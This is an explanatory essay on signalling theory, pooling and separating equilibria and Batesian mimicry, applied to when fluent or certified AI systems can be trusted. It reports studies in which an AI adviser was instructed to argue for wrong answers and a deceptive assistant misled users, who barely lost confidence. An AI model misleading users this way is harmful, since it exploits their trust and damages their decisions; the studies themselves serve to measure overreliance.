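# Pooling equilibria and the dilution of trust signals as capable AI systems multiply

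## What does it mean for a trust signal to stop working?

A trust signal is something people can observe and treat as a reason to rely on a person, firm or machine, such as a doctor's framed degree or a chatbot's fluent, confident answers. People use these signals because they usually find out whether the doctor or chatbot will serve them well only after relying on them. Signalling theory, which began in economics and is now also used in sociology and biology, studies when a signal carries information about a hidden quality. Roughly, a signal stops doing so when those who lack the quality give the signal as often as those who have it. Game theorists call a stable outcome of this kind a pooling equilibrium.

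Suppose a student puts the same physics question to two AI assistants. Both reply in clear, assured prose and give their reasons. One is nearly always right and the other is often wrong, but the student can't tell from the replies which is which. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested a harsher version of this case in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Psychology undergraduates answered thirty questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since retired, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. For some students it argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and for others it argued for the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the student. When students weren't told how they were doing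 along the way, the adviser that had argued for four right answers persuaded them 90% of the time, and the one that had argued for four wrong answers persuaded them 89% of the time.

The student here is the trustor, who decides whether to rely on a system. A firm or another AI agent can also be the trustor. The sender produces what the trustor sees, and may be the AI system itself, the company that developed it or a person using it. The sender's type is the hidden property that matters to the trustor, and the simplest theory allows only two types, trustworthy and untrustworthy. A display is anything observable that a trustor may read as evidence of type, such as tone, stated confidence or a test score.

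A sender can be untrustworthy without meaning any harm. In a companion experiment, Jones and colleagues asked students who had dealt with the always-wrong adviser why it had been wrong, and the students rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely. For a single decision the distinction hardly matters, since a wrong answer does the same damage either way. A sender's type also depends on the task. In *Trust in Society* (2001), Cook summarises Russell Hardin's view that trust has three parts, in the form "A trusts B to do X". An assistant can therefore be trustworthy for translation and untrustworthy for tax law.

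### How sure a trustor needs to be

Let relying on a trustworthy system gain the trustor G, let relying on an untrustworthy one cost L, and let declining bring 0. Write p for the probability that the system is trustworthy. Trusting then brings, on average,

pG − (1 − p)L.

That comes to zero or better when pG is at least (1 − p)L. Collecting the terms in p gives p(G + L) ≥ L, and so

p ≥ L / (G + L).

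The right-hand side is the trust threshold, which is 4/5 when G = 1 and L = 4. A trustor who would lose four times as much from a bad system as they would gain from a good one should rely on a system only if the probability that it is trustworthy is at least 80%. If the potential gain and loss are equal, the threshold drops to 50%.

The sociologist James Coleman arrived at the rule by comparing trust to a bet. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* (1981/82), he stated the same condition in odds, so that trust is justified when p/(1 − p) exceeds L/G. In one of his examples, a London merchant banker committed £200,000 within minutes because a Norwegian shipowner had asked for it over the telephone. Coleman gives no figure for the bank's gain, but if the owner's future business was worth, say, £5,000, the banker had to be about 98% sure of him.

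The rule makes two questionable assumptions, that the trustor neither fears nor enjoys risk and that declining has a value of zero. In real life, a person who turns down one adviser has to fall back on something else. In the student experiment, switching to a right answer gained about as much as switching to a wrong one lost, so the threshold was about a half. The students had got only about half of the thirty questions right, and the fifth conversation was about a question they felt very unsure of. They had little reason to resist, which probably explains part of the 89%. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues picked the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and had the adviser argue against that answer. Without feedback, the students' confidence did protect them, but the adviser's record still made no detectable difference. The adviser with the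 all-wrong record changed 48% of minds and the one with the all-right record 38%, a gap small enough to be chance.

### What a display adds to the estimate

A trustor looks for information, on Coleman's account, in order to move the estimate of p well clear of the threshold in one direction or the other. How far a display can move it depends on two rates: a, the share of trustworthy senders that show the display, and b, the share of untrustworthy senders that show it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a sender is trustworthy, once the trustor has seen the display, is

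pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The top line counts the trustworthy senders that show the display, and the bottom line counts all the senders that show it.

If 60 of 100 AI systems are trustworthy, then p = 0.6, and a trustor with a threshold of 0.8 who cannot tell them apart should rely on none of them. Suppose that 90% of the trustworthy systems and 20% of the untrustworthy ones show some display, perhaps a good report from an outside tester. That is 54 trustworthy systems and 8 untrustworthy ones. A system with the display is trustworthy with probability 54/62, or about 0.87, so the trustor should rely on it. A system without it is trustworthy with probability 6/38, or about 0.16. Relying on the 62 systems with the display brings 54 gains of 1 and 8 losses of 4, a net gain of 22, whereas relying on all 100 would bring a net loss of 100.

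Now suppose the display is a fluent answer, which all 100 systems can produce. After seeing it, the trustor still has a 60/100 probability that the sender is trustworthy, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The odds that a sender is trustworthy after the display equal the odds before it multiplied by a/b, which was 4.5 for the tester's report and is 1 for fluency. The ratio would also be 1 for a display that only a tenth of each type shows, so rarity alone does not make a display informative. *Signaling Trustworthiness* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2006) combines this ratio with the threshold, so that a trustor should act on a display when (a/b) × p/(1 − p) exceeds L/G.

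A display can stop being useful to a trustor well before the ratio reaches 1. If half of the untrustworthy systems obtain the good report instead of a fifth, 54 trustworthy and 20 untrustworthy systems show it, and the probability that a system showing it is trustworthy drops from 0.87 to 0.73. The report should still raise the trustor's estimate above 0.6, but no longer above a careful trustor's threshold of 0.8, so that trustor will decline with or without it. Dilution is this fall in how much a display raises the probability that its sender is trustworthy. The diluted report is still useful to someone with less to lose, whose threshold is 0.7.

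The advisers' arguments in the student experiments also carried some information. In the first conversations, before any adviser had a record, students discussed questions on which they felt sure of themselves, and they came round to true answers 84% of the time and to false ones 57%. By the fifth conversation, on the questions they knew least about, true answers had no advantage. How much a display reveals seems to depend partly on what the trustor knows enough to notice. Students who learned the correct answer after each conversation could use the adviser's record, which was a much better guide, and they did. In the experiment with confidently held answers, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 67% of them, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. The participants were students and the model was arguing as instructed, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary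 use. But the contrast between having feedback and lacking it appeared twice, the second time with random assignment.

In the experiment behind *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with an AI assistant's help. In the third round, some participants unknowingly received a deceptive assistant instead of the usual one. Their accuracy fell to around 20% on questions about parts of the video they had not watched. Their confidence in their answers barely changed.

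### Empty displays and false ones

A display can be true and still be uninformative. If every AI system truthfully reports passing a test that every system passes, the report is equally common among trustworthy and untrustworthy systems, so a/b is 1. A false display can also be informative. Suppose few trustworthy systems claim never to make mistakes, but many untrustworthy ones make that claim. The claim is always false, but a trustor who hears it should lower their estimate that the system is trustworthy, because a is smaller than b.

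Liao and Sundar (2022) distinguish these faults in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*. They call a cue warranted only if the developer uses it truthfully, it reflects something real about the system's abilities, purpose or workings, and it leads users to about as much trust as the system deserves. An attractive interface fails the second requirement even though nobody has lied. Source citations can fail the third. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews work in which citations raised users' trust even where they gave weak support. Fact-checking can expose a false cue, but it does little about an uninformative one, because every statement in it may be correct.

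### When senders respond to trustors

The rates a and b do not stay fixed, because senders choose their displays partly according to what trustors reward. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models this with employers and job applicants. Employers cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be, so they set wages by education, based on what earlier hires with the same education turned out to be worth. Applicants then decide how much education to get based on those wages. An equilibrium, in Spence's sense, is a set of employer beliefs that leads people to behave in ways that confirm those beliefs. In such an equilibrium, education can separate able applicants from less able ones even if it teaches them nothing. There are also equilibria in which everyone gets the same education and employers learn nothing from it, so a job requirement can persist indefinitely while serving no function.

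Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta applied this reasoning to trust in 2001. They argued that a trustor wants to know whether someone is the type of person who will do what they are trusted to do, but has only observable signs to judge by. In Cook's summary, this creates a secondary problem of trust, because the trustor must also decide whether to trust the signs. People who lack the quality have a motive to fake them. An untrustworthy sender that gives the same signs as a trustworthy one is an imitator, whether or not it means to be, and a chatbot that is fluent but wrong is an example. The same problem occurs in biology, where some harmless animals look like dangerous ones.

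In a separating equilibrium, only trustworthy senders use the signal, so it identifies them. In a pooling equilibrium, trustworthy and untrustworthy senders behave alike, so the signal doesn't help distinguish them. In partial pooling, only some untrustworthy senders use the signal, so it is informative but fallible. Which equilibrium arises depends largely on how burdensome the signal is for each type of sender.

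Trust can continue under pooling. If 90 systems in 100 are trustworthy and all 100 write fluently, fluency doesn't show which ones to trust, but 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.8, and a trustor who relies on all of them has a net gain of 50. *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2013) describes an equilibrium of this sort, in which trustors trust without any signal and trustworthy senders avoid the cost of sending one. In laboratory experiments in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland, some players could buy a costly signal before others decided whether to trust them. Przepiorka and Diekmann had expected this to raise trust where trustworthy players were scarce, but it did not raise trust overall, and under certain conditions it lowered it. They suggest that many players with a selfish reason to cheat honoured trust anyway, so the signal was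 less necessary than the theory assumed.

How much a trustor loses when a signal fails therefore depends on the mix of senders. Suppose the trustor gains 1 by relying on a trustworthy system and loses 4 by relying on an untrustworthy one. At first, all trustworthy systems show a certain display and no others do, and then every system acquires it. If 60 of 100 systems are trustworthy, the trustor had been gaining 60 by relying on those alone, but now declines all 100 and gains nothing, and the trustworthy systems lose their user. If 90 are trustworthy, the trustor now relies on all 100, and the gain falls from 90 to 50 because the trustor can no longer avoid the ten untrustworthy systems. Diekmann and Przepiorka give the general formula for this loss, (1 − p)L per encounter, where p is the share of trustworthy systems and L is the loss from relying on an untrustworthy one. A survey that measured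 only how much people rely on AI would show a collapse in the first case and a rise in the second, although the trustor is worse off in both.

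## When does a display separate the trustworthy from the untrustworthy?

Spence's answer depends on what a display costs each type of sender. Rasmusen (2005), in *Signalling*, illustrates this with a numerical version of the job market. Half of all workers produce output worth 2 and the other half 5.5. Workers know which half they belong to, but employers don't. Before looking for a job, a worker can buy one unit of education, which adds nothing to their output. It costs 8 divided by the worker's output, which is 4 for a low-ability worker and about 1.45 for a high-ability one. Two employers then bid for the worker, which pushes the wage up to the output they expect.

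Suppose employers expect 5.5 from educated workers and 2 from everyone else. A low-ability worker who buys education takes home 5.5 − 4 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 they would get without it. A high-ability worker takes home 4.05 instead of 2. Only high-ability workers buy education, so the employers' expectations are correct and nobody has a reason to change.

Education sorts these workers because being taken for a high-ability worker is worth 3.5, which is more than the 1.45 that education costs high-ability workers and less than the 4 it costs low-ability workers. Nobody would buy it if it cost everyone 4, and if it cost everyone 1.45, everybody would buy it and employers would soon notice that educated workers produced only 3.75 on average. Spence's critical assumption is that signalling costs less for more productive people. Without that difference, all applicants respond to the wages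 on offer in the same way.

A gap in the cost of education isn't always enough to separate workers by ability, though. Rasmusen next raises the output of high-ability workers from 5.5 to 12, which cuts their cost of education to 0.67 and widens the gap. The reward for looking able is now 10, so low-ability workers will buy education at a cost of 4, and the separating equilibrium disappears. In one of the two equilibria that remain, everybody buys education and earns 7, and employers learn nothing about ability from it. Spence points out that separation could also fail if education came only in fixed amounts. The smaller amount might cost too little to keep out less productive workers, and the larger might cost too much to be worthwhile for productive ones.

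If workers can buy any amount of education, high-ability workers can set themselves apart by buying an amount that would cost a low-ability worker 3.5, enough to cancel the gain from imitation. When low-ability workers pay 4 per unit, that amount is 7/8 of a unit, which costs a high-ability worker 1.27 and leaves them with 4.23. If the price per unit doubles for both types, the amount needed halves and high-ability workers still pay 1.27. If the price halves for low-ability workers alone, the amount needed doubles and high-ability workers pay 2.55. If both types pay the same price, high-ability workers have to spend the whole 3.5 and do no better than if they passed for low-ability workers. The burden on honest senders therefore depends on the ratio between the two costs, and it grows as imitation gets cheaper relative to honest signaling. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*,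 finds the same effect in a model where applicants can buy AI help. Easier imitation raises the standard a strong applicant has to reach, sometimes by enough to outweigh the effort AI saves.

Whether schooling works like this is disputed. Rasmusen lists objections by Layard and Psacharopoulos, including that employers seldom use ability tests, although a test is far cheaper than a degree. That objection applies to the model as an account of education, not to its reasoning about costs.

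### The same condition in a trust game

Unlike an employer setting a wage, a trustor often chooses only whether to rely on a system. The trustor's gain G and loss L are as before. Let B be what a sender gains when a trustor relies on it, perhaps a subscription or a contract. Showing the display costs a trustworthy sender cT and an untrustworthy one cU.

Suppose trustors rely on every sender that shows the display and on no others. A trustworthy sender nets B − cT if it shows the display and 0 if it doesn't, so it will show it as long as cT is at most B. An untrustworthy sender nets B − cU, and it will stay away as long as cU is at least B. The display separates the two types when

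cT ≤ B ≤ cU.

The trustors' rule is then always correct.

When an AI system makes a display, its developer usually bears the cost. A developer with a reliable system can pass a demanding outside test for little more than the fee, whereas a developer with an unreliable one would have to repair it first or find a way to cheat. The condition can also fail if users start paying far more for a system that looks reliable. B may then exceed cU, and a display that used to separate reliable systems from unreliable ones will stop doing so, even though the display itself hasn't changed.

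B may also differ between the types. In Diekmann and Przepiorka's model, a dishonest partner gains more from being trusted than an honest one, because the dishonest partner also keeps what they should have returned. Then cU has to exceed the larger gain, so a display that would deter a merely incompetent sender may not deter a fraudulent one.

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, applies the condition to AI agents that delegate work to other AI agents. Under current protocols, unreliable agents can list a skill for free, just as reliable ones can. Mittal proves that in this setting callers treat all agents alike, and that no provider will pay to make its agent more reliable because it couldn't demonstrate the improvement. A test restores separation if a reliable agent can afford to pass it and an unreliable one would spend more on passing than it gained. Part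 of that expense can be the future work an agent loses when it fails at its task. The paper derives these results from its assumptions and reports no experiments, so it can't show how real agent markets behave.

The condition allows cT to be zero. The owner of a sound used car can offer a warranty that will probably never cost them anything, while the owner of a bad one would pay for repeated repairs. Biologists long resisted this conclusion. Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle holds that an honest signal must burden the animal that sends it, as the peacock's train supposedly does. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) shows for a general class of models that the cost an honest sender pays does not affect whether honesty is stable. That cost can even be negative, so that the signal benefits its honest sender before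 anyone responds to it.

People behave much as this theory predicts. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) reports an experiment in which 196 students in Budapest played a signalling game. Senders of high or low quality chose a weak or a strong signal, and receivers decided whether to give them a resource worth 1,200 forints. In some rounds the strong signal cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more than the weak one and high-quality senders only 200 more, so the resource's value lay between the two extra costs. In other rounds the extra cost was the same for both types. The experimenters also varied the price high-quality senders paid for the strong signal, which was 100 forints, zero, or minus 100 (a payment to the sender). Whether the extra cost differed between the types affected honesty far more than this price did. When it differed,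 signals stayed very honest even if high-quality senders were paid to send the strong one.

### When untrustworthy senders can afford the display

Suppose cT and cU are both below B. Full separation is impossible, because an untrustworthy sender that could win trust with the display would show it. If every sender shows it, trustors still rely on them all as long as p, the share of trustworthy senders, is at least the threshold L/(G + L). Trustworthy senders then net B − cT, and untrustworthy ones net B − cU.

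When p is below the threshold, this arrangement is unstable, because trustors who see the display from every sender will decline everyone, and senders will then stop showing it. If only trustworthy senders showed the display, trustors would rely on it and untrustworthy senders would start to copy it. A stable outcome in which the display is still informative must lie between these extremes, with a fraction m of untrustworthy senders showing it and trustors relying on it with some probability r.

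Trustors will rely on some displays and decline others only if the two choices pay equally well. That happens when the probability that a sender with the display is trustworthy exactly equals the threshold:

p / (p + (1 − p)m) = L / (G + L).

Multiplying out gives p(G + L) = pL + (1 − p)mL. The pL cancels, leaving pG = (1 − p)mL, and so

m = pG / ((1 − p)L).

Untrustworthy senders, for their part, will split between showing the display and staying away only if it earns them nothing on average. That requires rB = cU, or

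r = cU / B.

A trustworthy sender then nets rB − cT, which equals cU − cT. This is positive, so all trustworthy senders show the display. None of this requires anyone to choose at random. If r is 0.3, three trustors in ten may rely on every display and the other seven on none.

Let G = 1 and L = 4, which puts the threshold at 0.8, and let B = 1, cT = 0.1 and cU = 0.3. If 90% of systems are trustworthy, every system, trustworthy or not, shows the display, and trustors rely on all of them. A trustworthy system has a net payoff of 0.9 and an untrustworthy one 0.7.

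If 75% of systems are trustworthy, m = 0.75/(0.25 × 4) = 0.75, so three quarters of the untrustworthy systems imitate them. Out of 400 systems, 300 are trustworthy and 75 others look the same, so the trustworthy share of these is 300/375 = 0.8, as expected. Trustors rely on a display only 30% of the time. A trustworthy system now nets 0.2, less than a quarter of what it netted before, and an untrustworthy one nets nothing.

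Trust falls suddenly when the share of trustworthy systems, p, drops below 0.8. At exactly 80%, trustors can still rely on every display. At 79%, about 94% of untrustworthy systems imitate, so 99 systems in 100 still show the display, but trustors rely on it only 30% of the time. Someone who tracked only how many systems showed the display would hardly notice a change. Trustors lose nothing at that point, because relying on everyone only breaks even for them at 80%. The senders lose instead, and each trustworthy one gives up B − cU, or 0.7, though it is no less reliable than before.

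Suppose the display then becomes easier to fake, and cU drops from 0.3 to 0.15. The share of untrustworthy systems that imitate stays at 75%, because cU doesn't appear in the formula for m. If more of them imitated, every display would be a bad bet and trustors would stop relying on any of them. Instead, trustors rely on the display half as often, 15% of the time, and a trustworthy system's net gain shrinks to 0.05. Imitation does jump when cU first drops below B, from no untrustworthy systems with cU at 1 or more to three quarters of them at 0.95.

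Similar results appear in biology, where this outcome is called a hybrid equilibrium. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) studies a game in which a chick can beg and a parent decides whether to feed it without knowing how hungry it is. If begging costs too little to separate hungry chicks from healthy ones, and hunger is too rare for the parent to feed without evidence, some healthy chicks beg and parents feed only some beggars. Kane and Zollman simulated evolution in a thousand random versions of the game where costly, fully honest begging was stable, and in another thousand where the partly honest outcome was stable. The partly honest outcome evolved considerably more often. As the cost of begging approached zero, this outcome moved towards one in which parents never feed any chick, just as r = cU/B goes to zero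 when cU does.

Their analysis also suggests that a population may not settle at the calculated rates. Honest signalling encourages trust, trust encourages cheating, cheating leads to distrust, and distrust makes cheating pointless, so the rates can circle the equilibrium indefinitely. A market with calculated rates of m = 0.75 and r = 0.3 might swing above and below those values for years. There is also some evidence that people reach partly honest outcomes. Számadó and colleagues, in the paper on their student experiment, cite a laboratory study by Rubin and others in which partly informative signalling developed.

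### When trust comes in degrees

The fixed rate of imitation depends on the trustor having only two options and a known threshold. Spence's employer can instead pay a little less when a signal becomes a little less reliable. In Vaccari's model, the evaluator likewise gives an application a score that rises smoothly with the estimated chance that the applicant is strong. Let Δ be the difference in score between a known strong applicant and a known weak one, and let v be a weak applicant's cost of submitting the same application as a strong one. More weak applicants imitate strong ones until the gain in score equals v. The estimated chance that such an application comes from a strong applicant is then v/Δ.

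Suppose a quarter of applicants are strong and v is half of Δ. A third of weak applicants then imitate, and an applicant who displays has a one-half chance of being strong. If AI help lowers v to 0.3Δ, 78% of weak applicants imitate and that chance drops to 0.3. At 0.25Δ, all of them imitate. In this case easier imitation does produce more imitators, and the display gradually loses value.

Many trustors with yes-or-no choices can together produce a similar result if their stakes differ. Suppose 75% of systems are trustworthy, B = 1, and the trustors' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a display leaves a system with a 75% chance of being trustworthy, 75% of trustors will trust it. The table compares this group with one in which every trustor has a threshold of 0.8.

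| Cost of imitation, cU | Threshold 0.8 for all: untrustworthy systems that imitate | Threshold 0.8 for all: trust in the display | Thresholds spread evenly: untrustworthy systems that imitate | Thresholds spread evenly: trust in the display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 90% | 33% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 30% | 100% | 75% |

When people's thresholds vary, there is no sudden drop at 0.8, and more people still trust a display that is very easy to produce, because many have little to lose. The single-threshold version probably best describes a group of similar buyers, such as hospitals choosing a diagnostic system. The varied-threshold version should better describe the public's use of chatbots, which ranges from recipes to legal questions.

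In either version, a trustworthy sender might try to set itself apart from imitators by making a bigger display. In the worked example, if both costs grew in proportion, a display three and a third times as large would cost an imitator 1 and a trustworthy system 0.33. An imitator would no longer gain from the display, and the trustworthy system would net 0.67 instead of 0.2. At p = 0.9, the trustworthy system already nets 0.9, so it has no reason to make the bigger display.

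Vaccari shows how AI can close off this escape. Weak applicants save more effort by using AI, so they start using it sooner. Over some range, each improvement to the application then takes a weak applicant with AI less effort than it takes a strong one still writing unaided. A slightly better letter therefore doesn't distinguish a strong applicant, who has to write a much better one to stand out. If the extra effort outweighs the benefit of being recognized, strong and weak applicants send the same letter. Strong applicants still need less effort overall, but they no longer have an advantage in making the improvements that would have set them apart.

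### Why the same costs can lead to different outcomes

Each result so far assumed what trustors believe, then checked that the outcome was consistent with that belief. Often more than one belief passes this check. In Rasmusen's first example, suppose employers think an educated worker is no more likely than anyone else to be able. They offer everyone 3.75, nobody buys education, and employers never see evidence that would correct them. With the same workers and costs as before, high-ability workers now get 3.75 instead of 4.05, and low-ability workers get 3.75 instead of 2. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) notes that a separating and a pooling equilibrium also both survive in a two-level version of Spence's market when the wage gap lies between the two types' costs.

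When education can take any value, there are infinitely many equilibria. With Rasmusen's numbers, any requirement from 7/8 of a unit to about 2.4 units separates high-ability workers from low-ability ones. At the top of that range, high-ability workers end up with a net payoff of 2, the same as if they had skipped school. There are also pooling equilibria at any education level up to 7/16 of a unit.

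Spence shows how two groups with identical abilities can end up in different positions. In his example, productive workers produce 2 and the others 1, and each unit of education costs the productive workers half as much. Any education requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two kinds of worker. If employers can tell men from women, they might require 1.1 units from men and 1.9 from women, and each group's behaviour would confirm what employers already believe about it. After education costs, productive men would earn 1.45 and productive women 1.05, and neither group could fix this by acting alone.

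So many outcomes are possible because evidence constrains beliefs only about signals that somebody sends. In *Signalling*, Kreps and Sobel (1994) explain that Bayes' rule determines what a trustor should conclude from a display that senders use, but if nobody uses it, the trustor can believe anything. They describe receivers who use beliefs as a threat by assuming that any unexpected signal comes from the worst type of sender. Senders therefore avoid such signals, and the assumption is never tested.

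The trust game has the same feature. At p = 0.9, trustors might take the lack of a display as a sign of an untrustworthy system, and then every system pays to show it. Or they might rely on every system with or without the display, as in the equilibrium that Przepiorka and Diekmann describe. Trustors do just as well in this second case, and no system pays. At p = 0.75, besides the outcome with m = 0.75 and r = 0.3, there is one in which no system shows the display and trustors rely on none of them. A trustor who saw the display anyway would assume that the sender had the typical 75% chance of being trustworthy, and would decline. A new kind of evidence about AI systems can go unused in the same way, however informative it would be, because nobody has yet learned how to read it. Game theorists have devised tests for discarding unreasonable beliefs of this kind, and Mittal uses one to argue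 that a good enough credential for AI agents would come into use.

Accidents can also determine what employers believe about educated workers. Rasmusen adds a one-in-a-thousand chance that a worker gets education for free, whatever their ability. Employers then occasionally meet an educated worker even when nobody buys education, and they can infer that this worker is as likely to be of low ability as of high. This gives them evidence for ignoring education, so the pooling equilibrium survives almost unchanged. If only able workers ever got the free education, employers would infer that educated workers are able and start to pay them more.

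It can be hard to tell from outside whether a market is in a pooling or a separating equilibrium. Rasmusen imagines job applicants who have all studied the company's history before the interview. Their preparation seems to reveal nothing about them, but less serious applicants may have decided not to apply because they knew they would have to prepare. Similarly, if every AI vendor on a hospital's shortlist has passed an outside audit, the hospital can't tell from the shortlist alone whether any vendor could pass the audit or whether it kept bad vendors off the list.

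## How common can imitators become before a signal fails?

In the trust game with stakes of four to one, a display fails once more than one in five senders is an imitator. Biologists have studied a similar limit in animals since the naturalist Henry Walter Bates wrote about the butterflies of the Amazon in 1862. Some harmless species look like species that sting or poison, and predators that have learned to avoid the harmful species avoid the look-alikes too. This is called Batesian mimicry, in which the look-alike is the mimic and the animal it resembles is the defended species. For instance, many hoverflies have the black and yellow stripes of a wasp but no sting.

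Mimicry should work less well as mimics become more common, because predators learn from what they attack. A sting makes a bird less willing to attack the next striped insect, and a harmless hoverfly makes it more willing. As hoverflies multiply, a smaller share of the bird's attacks end in a sting, and at some point the stripes no longer deter it.

### The predator's rule

That point depends on what the bird stands to gain and lose. Let a meal be worth M, let attacking a defended animal do harm H, and let leaving an animal alone bring 0. If a share q of the animals with the warning pattern are mimics, and the predator can't tell which, attacking one brings, on average,

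qM − (1 − q)H.

This is a loss when qM is less than (1 − q)H. Collecting the terms in q gives q(M + H) < H, so the predator should avoid the pattern when

q < H / (M + H).

If a sting harms a bird four times as much as a meal benefits it, the bird gains on average from attacking striped insects only when more than 80% of them are hoverflies. Counting each meal as 1, a bird that attacks 100 striped insects, 70 of them hoverflies, gains 70 from meals and loses 120 from stings, a net loss of 50. If 90 are hoverflies, it gains 90 and loses 40, a net gain of 50.

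The rule assumes that the predator knows the share of mimics, cannot tell the two species apart and has nothing else to eat. Real predators seldom meet all three conditions, and each unmet condition moves the threshold.

### What predators do as mimics multiply

In *Experimental Studies of Mimicry*, Brower (1960) gave caged starlings a mixture of distasteful mealworms and edible ones that looked the same. When 10%, 30% or 60% of the mealworms were edible mimics, the starlings rejected about 80% of the mimics. When 90% were mimics, they rejected only 17%. The rule predicts this level protection followed by a sharp drop if the birds' threshold was between 60% and 90% mimics. In that case, the harm to a starling from eating a distasteful mealworm was between 1.5 and 9 times the benefit of eating an edible one.

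An experiment with great tits found a more gradual change. In *Imperfect Batesian mimicry*, Mappes, Alatalo and Lindström (1997) offered the birds prey one at a time in random order, as they might come across insects in the wild, and used mimics that only roughly resembled the defended prey. Mimics and defended prey both survived better the fewer mimics there were. We would expect a gradual change if birds have different thresholds, or if each bird has to guess the share of mimics from a few encounters.

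*Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry* (Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of wild birds' responses to two butterflies. *Adelpha iphiclus* is probably distasteful, because its caterpillars eat plants rich in alkaloids, although the team knew of no toxin tests on adults. *Adelpha serpa* looks nearly identical and is probably edible. The researchers placed 500 paper copies of each species across 100 spots in a Costa Rican forest, and the same number in Ecuador. The copies had plasticine bodies that kept beak marks. Over four days, birds in Costa Rica attacked 30 copies of the defended species and 56 of the mimic. In Ecuador they attacked 10 and 9, respectively.

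The likely reason is that the defended species was far more common in Ecuador, where the researchers recorded 84 of them and one mimic. In Costa Rica they recorded 36 defended butterflies and 22 mimics, so about 38% were mimics. If mimicry failed there at 38%, it failed well below the 60% at which Brower's starlings still avoided mimics. But the 38% figure is unreliable, because the traps in Costa Rica caught only the defended species. Counts by eye and net alone gave 18 defended butterflies and 22 mimics. In the months before the experiment, the team recorded one defended butterfly and 12 mimics, so the birds may have been living mostly among mimics.

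The Ecuadorian result has a weakness too, since it rests on 19 attacks. If birds there had shared the Costa Rican birds' preference for the mimic, chance would have produced a split at least this even about 9% of the time. Ecuador may also have had fewer birds or more other food for them.

In Costa Rica, birds still avoided the defended species while attacking its mimic, so the pattern had not lost all its meaning. They attacked an unrelated edible butterfly 52 times, far more often than the defended species. They could avoid one and attack the other only by telling them apart, perhaps by a slight difference in the white of the wings. The predator's rule covers only mimics that a predator can't or doesn't distinguish from the defended species, and *Adelpha serpa* seems no longer to be one of them.

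Birds can learn very fine distinctions when they benefit from doing so. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, blended 3D scans of flies and wasps to make insects that were a quarter, half or three quarters wasp. They glued the printed insects to the lids of small dishes, put a mealworm under every lid except those with a pure wasp, and let wild great tits choose. After about ten days the birds left the pure wasps until last and could tell them even from the three-quarter wasps. However, a wrong choice wasted only a little of a bird's time. In a second experiment, which used the same method with a more confusing set of insects, the birds discriminated much less well. Taylor and colleagues suggest that wild birds that spare crude mimics may lack the motivation to look harder rather than the ability.

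Predators can also test an insect by tasting it. In *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues (2022) put out 4,800 mealworms in twelve parks in Nanning, China, and Kyoto, Japan. They injected some with bitter quinine and others with water, which left them edible, and mounted them all on squares of the same colour. The edible share ranged from 0% to 100% in 20-point steps. In both cities, birds most often bit into a mealworm and left the rest when 40% or 60% were edible. Colour is least informative at those proportions, so tasting is most useful. But they tested each proportion in only one park per city, so differences between the parks' birds could account for some of the pattern.

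### When mimics outnumber the animals they copy

Some mimics are much more common in nature than the defended species they copy, although textbooks often say that mimics must be rarer. The predator's rule implies that they must be rarer only when H is no larger than M. *A Rare Model Limits the Distribution of its More Common Mimic* (Ries and Mullen, 2008) used 29 years of butterfly counts by volunteers across North America. The red-spotted purple resembles the pipevine swallowtail, which is distasteful. Further north, the red-spotted purple gives way to the white admiral, a form of the same species that doesn't resemble the swallowtail. The mimetic form persists where the swallowtail is rare, and the switch occurs over a short distance at the edge of the swallowtail's range. An earlier analysis of the counts, *The biogeography of a mimicry complex* (Ries and Mullen, 2007), places the start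 of the switch where the ratio of swallowtails to mimics drops to nearly zero. The counts don't record attacks, so they can't show why so few swallowtails are enough to protect the mimics.

One possible explanation is that the defended species is very unpleasant. If H is 99 times M, the threshold is 99%. Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, varied the harm with 30 people playing predators. The players decided whether to attack rectangles made of blue and yellow pixels. Attacking a harmless rectangle earned a point. Attacking a defended one, which was about half blue, lost a point and triggered a wristband that gave some players a mild electric shock and others only a vibration. Harmless rectangles ranged from 20% to 80% blue. The harmless rectangles that the shock group left alone were about six percentage points further from an even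 mix of colours than those the vibration group left alone. A harsher penalty therefore protected poorer imitations. The effect is less clear in animals. In the great tit experiment, more distasteful defended prey survived better, but any benefit to their mimics was too small to rule out chance.

Plentiful food has much the same effect as a harsh penalty. Suppose a predator that leaves an animal alone can eat something else worth A. It should then avoid the pattern when qM − (1 − q)H is less than A, which gives

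q < (H + A) / (M + H).

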